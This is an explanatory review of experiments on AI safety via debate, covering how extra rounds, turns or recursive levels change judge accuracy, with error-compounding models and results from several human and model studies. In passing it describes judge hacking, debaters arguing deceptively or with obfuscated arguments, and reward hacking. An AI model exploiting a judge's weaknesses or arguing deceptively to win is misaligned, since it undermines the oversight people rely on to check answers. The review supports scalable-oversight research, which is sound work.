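# Does judge accuracy change as AI debates get deeper? The experimental evidence on rounds, turns and levels of argument

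## What debate depth means and how accuracy is measured

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training method in which copies of one system debate each other many times and each copy learns whatever persuades the judge. Researchers have since run such debates with human and machine debaters, varying, among other things, how long the debates last.

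For example, two debaters might argue over why the captain of a supply ship, in a science-fiction story of about twenty pages, turns back one day short of a colony. The correct answer is that she found out the food on board had spoiled, and the wrong answer is that the ship was running out of fuel. Only the debaters have read the story. The honest debater, meaning the one who argues for the correct answer, quotes a line in which the captain seals the hold and forbids the crew to eat from it. The opponent quotes a line in which the fuel needle is lower than she has ever seen it. The judge has to choose an answer based only on these speeches.

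Most current AI training depends on human feedback, which is only as good as the person giving it. Once a system knows more than its supervisor, the supervisor may reward answers that merely sound right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways around this problem. Debate is a candidate because it gives a second system an incentive to point out what the supervisor would miss. Its success depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

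Depth matters here because a refutation may itself need an answer. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would pick Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. Irving and colleagues would let the debate continue until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

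They also make the point with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If one debater makes one statement, the judge can settle any problem whose solution is quick to check, such as a sudoku. Each further statement, with the debaters alternating, extends this to a class of problems that theorists believe is larger. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

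That result holds for debaters who play optimally, but real debaters make mistakes. If the honest debater has some chance of making a mistake at every step, the chance of a wrong verdict may grow with each step (error compounding). A longer debate also leaves more room to bring out evidence and expose a lie, so experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Rounds, turns and levels

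A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each debater. Researchers usually lengthen a debate by adding rounds to a single linear transcript. In the story example, the honest debater might use the second round to show that the captain refuels at a station two pages after the line about the needle, while the opponent claims that she sealed the hold for a customs inspection. In a third round, each would attack the other's latest point. The judge then reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict on the original question.

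*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds as standard, with both debaters writing at the same time and a limit of 150 words per speech. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided after each round whether to continue. In a 2023 update on its debate research, Anthropic preferred the linear form because it expected this form to be less brittle than a debate that narrows to a single crux, though some questions would take an extreme amount of work to resolve.

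Other experiments add turns to a sequence of proposal, critique and rebuttal, in which only the proposer gives an answer. For example, the proposer writes that the captain turned back because of the spoiled food, a critic attacks this with the passage about the fuel needle, and the proposer replies that she refuelled. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares one, two and three turns of this kind, labelled A, AB and ABA. The judge again reads every speech, but decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct instead of choosing between two answers.

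In a recursive debate, depth is the number of levels of argument. The honest debater splits the answer into sub-claims, for example that the captain learned before turning back that the food had spoiled, and that the ship had enough fuel to reach the colony. The opponent chooses one to dispute, say the fuel. The honest debater then splits that claim into two more: the ship refuelled after the passage about the low needle, and a full tank covers the remaining distance. If the opponent disputes the refuelling, one quoted sentence can settle it. Each step from a claim to one of its sub-claims is a level. The judge rules only on the last sub-claim, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

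The 2018 paper gives a clearer example from arithmetic. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob names one of the quarters, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty levels. Apart from the final test, the judge does nothing harder than adding and subtracting.

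So the judge has more to read with every extra round or turn, but hardly any more with extra levels. However, a mistake can do much more damage in a recursive debate. Suppose the honest debater carelessly says that a full tank covers twice the distance it really does. The opponent picks that sub-claim and wins, even though the honest debater was right that the captain turned back because of the food. In a linear debate, the same slip would appear in the transcript alongside the point about the sealed hold, so the judge might treat it as minor, and the honest debater could correct it in the next round.

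"Debate" can also mean a technique in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two because these discussions have no judge to persuade.

### The hidden story and the baselines

The story example resembles a real test based on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long passages that much of the early work on debate used. Michael and colleagues drew on its hard subset, in which most of five readers with 45 seconds to skim the passage chose wrongly, while every reader with unlimited time chose correctly. For each question, they kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Their stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only the parts that the debaters quoted.

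Researchers call this a hidden-information set-up. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving debaters more information than the judge as a stand-in for better reasoning, because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. Software checks that quotations are genuine, so debaters can quote selectively to mislead the judge but cannot invent quotations.

When the judge cannot see the source text, longer debates can reveal more of it through quotations. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, each speech could quote up to 250 characters, so a round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story. With enough rounds, the debaters could have revealed the whole story and made the debate unnecessary, so the researchers deducted a small penalty from the judge's score for each extra round. Even so, a judge who does better after four rounds than after one may simply have read more of the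 story.

In tasks without hidden text, an extra round can add reasoning but can't show the judge a new passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, coding and logic questions of this kind, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model.

A debate accuracy figure also needs a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues meant it to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. A simpler baseline has the judge answer with no help. Khan and colleagues report all three conditions for their most persuasive debaters on QuALITY stories. Human judges reached 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. Chance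 is 50%, so the unaided models evidently did no better than guessing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, using the first answer as the baseline. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win over it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with consultancy also doesn't measure the effect of depth, which requires comparing a debate with a shortened version of the same debate on the same questions.

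### What the studies measure

Even when two experiments both vary depth, they may not report the same outcome.

| Outcome | What it is | What guessing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | Share of debates in which the judge's verdict is correct | 50% with two answers |
| Proposer accuracy | Share of correct answers from the model that researchers trained or selected to win | Depends on the task |
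| Calibration | How closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right | Can be perfect |
| Win rate | Share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater | 50% with two debaters |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between verdicts and truth beyond what chance would produce, up to 1 | 0 |

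Calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, a judge whose confidence in the right answer rises from 55% to 95% is correct both times. Michael and colleagues measure calibration with expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies, where 0 is perfect calibration.

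The agreement statistics exist because plain accuracy can overstate how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers and 80 are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate but has caught none of the wrong answers. A second judge, who approves 66 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones, is also 80% accurate. Cohen's kappa, the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, is 0 for the first judge and about 0.46 for the second. The Matthews correlation is 0 by convention for the first and about 0.47 for the second. The problem is especially serious in training, because the share of correct answers shifts as the proposer changes. This is one reason Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation for their 2026 training study.

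Proposer accuracy is another separate measure. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which applied selection pressure to proposers, critics and rebuttals in 2026, notes that it can rise when judge accuracy does not. Training needs only a signal that is informative on average, and a mediocre judge may provide one. Win rate can rise while judge accuracy falls. If a consultant learns to win every time, whichever answer he has to defend, the judge is exactly 50% accurate. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater or proposer wins more often by exploiting the judge's weaknesses while accuracy falls.

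Judge accuracy after three rounds on QuALITY and proposer accuracy after three turns on programming problems cannot be plotted on one curve, because they describe different parties and start from different baselines. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a common measure, the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer when an AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer when an AI argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Few experiments report it, so comparisons across studies must rely mostly on the direction of change within each one.

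### Fall, plateau or rise

Within one experiment, accuracy can fall as the debate gets deeper. This could happen if errors compound, if the judge loses track of the argument in a long transcript, or if a dishonest debater uses the extra room to make an obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Accuracy can also level off, perhaps because one round already settled the question or because the debaters start repeating themselves. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, 35% of the quoted material had appeared before, compared with 3% for human debaters. Accuracy could also stay flat because gains and losses cancel out. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who found no significant effect of the number of turns, suggest that this may be because extra turns should, in theory, help only on harder problems, and they used grade-school mathematics.

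If accuracy rises as debates get deeper, the honest debater may have used the extra rounds to refute a lie. The judge may instead have seen more of a hidden text, or benefited from the extra computation a stronger model did on the question. Any of these causes can produce the same graph of accuracy against depth, so to tell them apart one has to know what else changed when the debate got longer.

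## What simple models predict as debates get longer

A few formulas show how large each of these effects could be and how accuracy would change with depth if that effect acted alone. They model a debate as a series of rounds. In each round, the honest debater may make a mistake and the judge may learn something.

### Every step must be right

Suppose the honest debater has a chance e of making a mistake in each round, and any mistake loses the debate. The chance of getting through d rounds without a mistake is (1 − e)^d. Judge accuracy is then this factor times the judge's accuracy in a debate without mistakes. With e = 5%, the factor is 0.86 after three rounds, 0.74 after six and 0.60 after ten.

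Even a very small error rate per step makes a perfect run unlikely if there are enough steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which each step goes right 99% of the time, and the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. With a 5% error rate, this happens at 14 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task.

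The formula seems to fit recursive debate best. If Alice had a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of the twenty or so levels in the prime-counting example, about 36% of her debates would be free of mistakes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a debater who makes a mistake in round two is no more likely to make one in round three. It also assumes that nobody can repair a mistake and that every mistake, however minor, is fatal.

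### Evidence accumulates

Now suppose the debaters never make mistakes and each round gives the judge more information. The judge's belief can be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the judge gives to the right and wrong answers, so zero means undecided. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses debates in which each argument is an independent piece of evidence, so each one shifts the log-odds and the shifts add up. For example, if the quotation about the sealed hold is four times as likely to appear in a story where the food has spoiled as in one where it hasn't, an undecided judge should move to 80% for spoiled food.

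Not every round will help, since the opponent also has quotations. Suppose each round moves the log-odds toward the truth by m on average, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. After d rounds the average total is md, but its standard deviation is only s√d, because the noise in different rounds partly cancels. The judge is right when the total is above zero, which has probability Φ(m√d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m/s = 0.5, accuracy is 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after four and 0.93 after nine.

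Psychologists use the same arithmetic for perception. In drift-diffusion models, such as the one in *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, an observer adds up noisy evidence over time. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, thirteen people compared the brightness of two disks. They were right 72.9% of the time after one second, 76.7% after two and 79.6% after three. Starting from the one-second figure, the formula predicts 80.6% and 85.5%, so people gained less from extra time than an ideal accumulator would. The study also notes that accuracy could rise without any accumulation if people wait for a single moment clear enough to decide on. A debate judge might likewise be waiting for one decisive quotation instead of adding up the evidence.

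Accuracy in a real debate might flatten sooner than the formula predicts, for two reasons. First, debaters who start with their strongest evidence have only weaker evidence left for later rounds. (Theoretical work on group discussions, covered later, predicts that gains grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.) Second, the formula applies when the experimenter fixes the length. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* also describes observers who answer as soon as the difference in evidence reaches a threshold, so they end every trial with the same net evidence. A judge who stopped this way would be about as accurate after two rounds as after six, even if every round had helped. This matters for the data of Michael and colleagues, whose judges chose when to stop.

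### Both effects at once

If each round gives the judge more information but any mistake by the honest debater still loses the debate, accuracy is the product of the two formulas. This table uses e = 5% and m/s = 0.5.

| Rounds | Chance of no slip so far | Accuracy from evidence alone | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
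| 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

Accuracy peaks at three rounds, but the rise is only three points, which would take thousands of debates to detect. An experimenter who tried one to four rounds would probably conclude that length makes no difference. Yet in every round, 5% of the debates still free of mistakes are lost, so a plateau, or a peak near three rounds, is compatible with errors compounding steadily from the start.

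The peak depends heavily on the assumptions. With e = 10%, accuracy is highest after one round, at 62%, and falls to 59% after three. With e = 1%, it rises until the tenth round, when it reaches 85%. With e = 5%, if a slip only reduces the judge to guessing, accuracy peaks at 79% after six rounds. Two experiments could therefore give different results on whether longer debates help just because their debaters have different error rates.

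*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in a formal model without a judge, in which debaters try to reach the truth together. If they never accept an invalid argument, longer debates bring them closer to the truth. If they sometimes accept one, they can rule out the truth, and further arguments may lead them further from it. In that case, strategies that involve less arguing do better in long debates.

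### Opponents, copies and repeated mistakes

The formula for slips leaves out the opponent, who can also make mistakes. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by pointing out a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. Under this rule, a single slip is meant to lose the debate, whichever debater makes it. Suppose the honest debater slips in 5% of rounds and the dishonest one in 10%, because a false answer is harder to defend. Each always catches the other's slips, the first to slip loses, and the judge guesses if neither has slipped or both first slip in the same round. Accuracy is then 53% after one round and 64% after ten, and it levels off at 67%. The honest debater is more likely to have slipped as the debate gets longer, but accuracy still rises because the opponent is more likely to slip first.

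This only works if the debaters notice mistakes and the judge listens when they point them out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges did almost as well when the two sides could not see each other's arguments. Either the models weren't really refuting each other, or the judge gained little from the refutations. In both cases, a longer debate would give little opportunity to punish a lie or correct an honest mistake.

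Repair can work very well when it happens at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the system drew at least three responses for each step of a puzzle, chose the next move by vote, and completed more than a million steps without an error. But voting helps only if the responses don't share the same mistake.

Debaters often share mistakes because experimenters commonly use two copies of one model. If both copies misunderstand how the ship's fuel gauge works, the opponent can't point out the honest debater's error, and the honest debater can't expose a lie that depends on the same misunderstanding. The misunderstanding may affect every round, in which case the noise would not fully cancel. If the noise in any two rounds has a correlation of 0.25, the evidence formula with m/s = 0.5 gives 78% after four rounds instead of 84%, and accuracy would plateau at 84%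 even if neither debater ever slipped.

A mistake may also repeat instead of accumulating. A debater who misreads the passage about the fuel needle in round one will probably misread it again in round three. If all mistakes repeated this way, 5% of debates would be lost at any length.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the correctness of a long text depends on a few key decisions, with a much lower error rate everywhere else. If two rounds out of ten are decisive and have a 5% error rate, while the other eight have 0.5%, the chance of a clean debate is 87%, compared with 60% if all ten had a 5% error rate. The paper's argument is about how language models work, and the numbers here are only an illustration. Debate designers can also try to limit the effect of an error. For recursive debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires that small errors about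 sub-claims have only a small effect on the claim above them.

### Do language-model errors compound at a steady rate?

Researchers have tested the geometric formula on models working alone, mostly on tasks where software can check the answer. These experiments have no opponent and no judge, so they provide evidence about the error rate e but not about how a slip affects a debate.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined during the task, whereas it is constant in the formula.

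To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen proportion of wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. This is strong evidence that errors are not independent, because the researchers controlled the earlier errors directly. However, the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. So a mistake in round one might cause more mistakes later for some debaters but not for others.

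Other tests also find errors growing faster than a constant rate would allow. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on shifting every letter in a string, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, with up to 100 problems at each length. The constant-rate formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then collapsed, at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 across the combinations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the symbol strings in separate pieces, the length at which it got half of them right rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Starting afresh seems to reset some of the accumulated error. A new speech in a debate is only a partial fresh start, since the debater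 still reads the earlier transcript.

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), reasoning models had to work out whether two variables were equal by following a chain of equalities. Their error rate rose from about 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven. The paper calls this growth geometric, but the geometric formula, which assumes a constant error rate per step, predicts a rise to only about 0.09%.

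Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated software services. Based on each model's success rate on individual tasks, the geometric formula predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did after the researchers excluded two groups of chains that included many no model had solved. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final task and the earlier tasks it depended on. The researchers also suggest that success is correlated, so a model that handles the early tasks in a particular service tends to handle the later ones too. If debates work the same way, compounding the error rate from one-round debates would overstate how much accuracy falls in longer ones.

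A geometric formula can fit success rates at different lengths well even when the error rate per step is rising. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task, and the geometric formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations. Yet accuracy on individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

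The error rate can also seem to fall over rounds when it is constant within each debate. Suppose half of all debates have no risk of a slip and the other half have a 10% risk per round. The average risk in the first round is 5%, but after ten rounds 67% of debates are still free of slips, compared with 60% if every debate had a 5% risk per round. The average risk falls because the riskier debates tend to slip early, so the remaining ones are mostly risk-free. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task, and mentioned this effect in a footnote. In 2026 he concluded that the rate declines.

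Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves Ord relied on, from the research organisation METR, can't establish this. The same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task, depending on how much the tasks differ from one another. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

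With this method, Zhao finds no evidence that failure rates decline within a task. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier data, the rates appear to rise. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued for longer. In the later data, they also depend on how METR obtained the human completion times.

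## Human debates of different lengths

In five studies, human judges evaluated linear debates that ranged from one speech per side to as many rounds as the judge wanted. No study randomly assigned judges to short or long debates, so each gives only indirect evidence about the effect of length.

### One speech each, then a reply

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) has the shortest debates. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY and wrote arguments, each for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quoted snippets. The two arguments on a question were written independently, so neither rebutted the other.

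The judges were 194 crowd workers, who could open the whole story for only 90 seconds. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the snippets, and the story with the snippets and arguments.

Showing judges snippets improved their accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. On the remaining questions, adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points.

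Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the result either, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

Judges did favour longer arguments, whichever side made them. Each extra ten words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the argument supported, and each extra snippet 4.2 points. The correct and incorrect arguments were about equally long, so this bias probably cancelled out here, but it might not in a debate where one side writes more.

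Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate may need speeches that respond to each other. Most of the same team then tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring writers to attack the existing arguments. In one story, a machine carries a group of people off to its masters, and the wrong answer says the masters are bounty hunters. The honest side's opening argument had pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Its counter-argument repeated this and added a quotation in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

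The judges were the better-performing half of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They gave one judgment after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. A comparison group followed the same procedure but saw snippets without arguments. Judges could also abstain. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid off if they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

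| Abstaining pays below | Judge sees story and | Right / wrong, first judgment | Right / wrong, second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | Snippets | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| 60% confidence | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| 75% confidence | Snippets | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| 75% confidence | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

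Under the first scheme, the extra turn made almost no difference. Under the second, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 percentage points after the counter-arguments, but it also rose by 3.4 points for judges who saw no arguments and only had a second look at the story and snippets. That leaves less than one point that could be due to the counter-arguments. The researchers found no significant effect of the arguments or of the second judgment. With so few judges (the reported statistics imply 13 in the analysis), a real gain or loss of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

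The design comes closer than the other human studies to isolating the effect of a turn, because the same judge answers the same question before and after it. Judges did no better after the extra turn, even though the honest side argued well. Members of the team read four of the stories in full and rated the arguments from 1 to 10. The opening arguments averaged 7.5 for the correct answers and 7.2 for the wrong ones, and the counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1, so the honest side's lead grew from 0.3 to 0.8. Judges may have trusted their own reading of the story more than either side's account of it.

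### Debates the judge could end

Michael and colleagues took away the judge's access to the story. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Both sides wrote opening statements at the same time, then took turns. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and chose whether to continue.

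| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Information per round (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 |

The ten-point accuracy gap between human debate and human consultancy was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The researchers put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5% because some questions had disputable answers. Human debates took significantly fewer rounds than the other settings and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, against 5.8% for human consultancies.

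The last column shows how far the judge's probability for the correct answer moved between the start and end of the debate, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the number of rounds. Going from 50% to 100% is one bit. At 0.09 bits per round, judges gained only about a quarter of a bit in an average human debate. That seems little for judges who were right 84% of the time, but confident mistakes lower the average sharply. A judge who moves from 50% to 99% on the correct answer gains 0.99 bits, while one who moves from 50% to 1% loses 5.6, so one confident wrong verdict cancels almost six confident right ones.

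This figure can't show whether later rounds helped judges less than earlier ones, because it spreads the total evenly over all rounds. A judge who learned everything in round one would score the same after three rounds as one who learned everything in round three.

In one of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues chose to publish, a later round decided the verdict. The judge had to determine why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%, partly because he or she had overlooked a mention of arms in the honest debater's quotation. A verdict after that first round would have been wrong. The probability rose to 60% after round two. In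 round three, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge ended the debate at 99%.

Sorting all 154 debates by length and comparing accuracy would be misleading. The judge decided on the length after reading the arguments, so length is partly a result of how clear those arguments were. In an experiment, the researcher would set the length without regard to how the debate was going.

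Suppose half of the debates are easy, and their judges feel sure after one round, stop, and are right 95% of the time. In the other half, judges would be right only 55% of the time after one round, so they continue and reach 70% after three. A graph of accuracy by length would suggest that longer debates make judges less accurate, even though the extra rounds raised overall accuracy from 75% to 82.5%.

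The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Human debates were shorter and more accurate than human consultancies, but cutting consultancies short might not have made them more accurate. Judges found consultants hard to trust, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, so they kept asking questions.

Because the judges stated their probabilities after every round, the data could in principle show how accuracy developed within each debate. Michael and colleagues used these probabilities to plot calibration with all rounds pooled, but their main results don't break accuracy down by length. A round-by-round plot would also have to account for judges who had already stopped, since averaging only the debates still running in round four would leave out the easy ones.

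The researchers looked for judges who stopped too early. Of about 24 wrong debate verdicts, 25% (roughly six) came after a single round, and another 8% (roughly two) came immediately after the judge switched sides. In both situations, the opponent had no chance to reply to whatever had persuaded the judge. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in such cases. This seems sensible, but the figures alone don't prove that early stopping caused the errors, because they don't show how many judges stopped after one round and were right.

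The penalty for continuing was small enough that a judge at 90% confidence would recover it if another round raised that confidence by two percentage points. The researchers suspect that judges also considered their own time and effort, which the scoring rule did not include.

Letting the debaters choose the length worked no better. In early pilots, the two sides debated without input from the judge until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who didn't. At other times, the debaters kept arguing the same points because they couldn't tell whether the judge considered them settled.

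In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 21% they failed to respond to the opponent. Only 8%, about two debates, involved a false statement by the honest debater that the opponent exposed. This mistake is the closest to the slip in the geometric formula. A missing quotation is different because the debater can still supply it in the next round, if there is one.

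### Three fixed rounds

Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't stop early. The researchers chose three rounds as the minimum for real interaction, since a debater can criticise the opponent in round two and defend against criticism in round three. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions across debates and consultancies.

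The experiment also compared static debates, in which the judge read a finished transcript, with interactive debates, in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was the same in both, which surprised the researchers, because interaction lets a judge direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. If interaction works similarly with human debaters, the freedom to ask questions probably can't explain much of the difference between Michael and colleagues' results and the earlier null results.

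Khan and colleagues then examined all 161 wrong verdicts, reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers could attach several causes to one verdict, so the percentages for each cause in debates add up to more than 100.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Share of wrong verdicts |
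|---|---|
| Correct debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| Correct debater didn't answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
| Correct answer is hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Correct answer requires large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| Debate was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 9% |

This is the most direct evidence on mistakes by honest debaters. They often failed to use a line in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones, which wasted part of the extra length.

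Poor quotations appeared in 67% of the debates that ended wrongly. These were 12% of all debates, so about 8% of debates had both a poor quotation and a wrong outcome. Turning this into an error rate per round requires assuming that the poor quotations caused these wrong outcomes and that such errors happen at a constant rate. The rate would then be about 2.7% per round, and a ten-round debate would be lost this way 24% of the time.

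This calculation is unreliable for several reasons. The researchers searched for mistakes only in debates that ended wrongly, so nobody knows how often the honest debater chose poor quotations and won anyway. They didn't record which round each mistake happened in. Some verdicts might have been wrong even with better quotations, especially where the answer was hard to show by quoting. Four to eight judges answered each question under each protocol, so a single difficult question could produce several of the wrong verdicts.

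When the researchers pooled several judges' answers to the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. So the pooled answer was right on most questions that some judges got wrong. The researchers leave open whether pooling corrects the judges' mistakes or evens out differences in how well the debaters argued.

The study never gave human judges more than three rounds, but 16 judges answered a questionnaire after an early phase. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These answers give some indication of how confident the judges felt, but they don't show whether more rounds would have made them more accurate.

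The team also varied speech length in one experiment with 32 questions, using 80 to 110 words per speech in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so tripling the length probably made little difference. But longer speeches aren't equivalent to more rounds, because the opponent gets no additional chance to reply.

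### Before and after the debate

Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and instead asked about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict.

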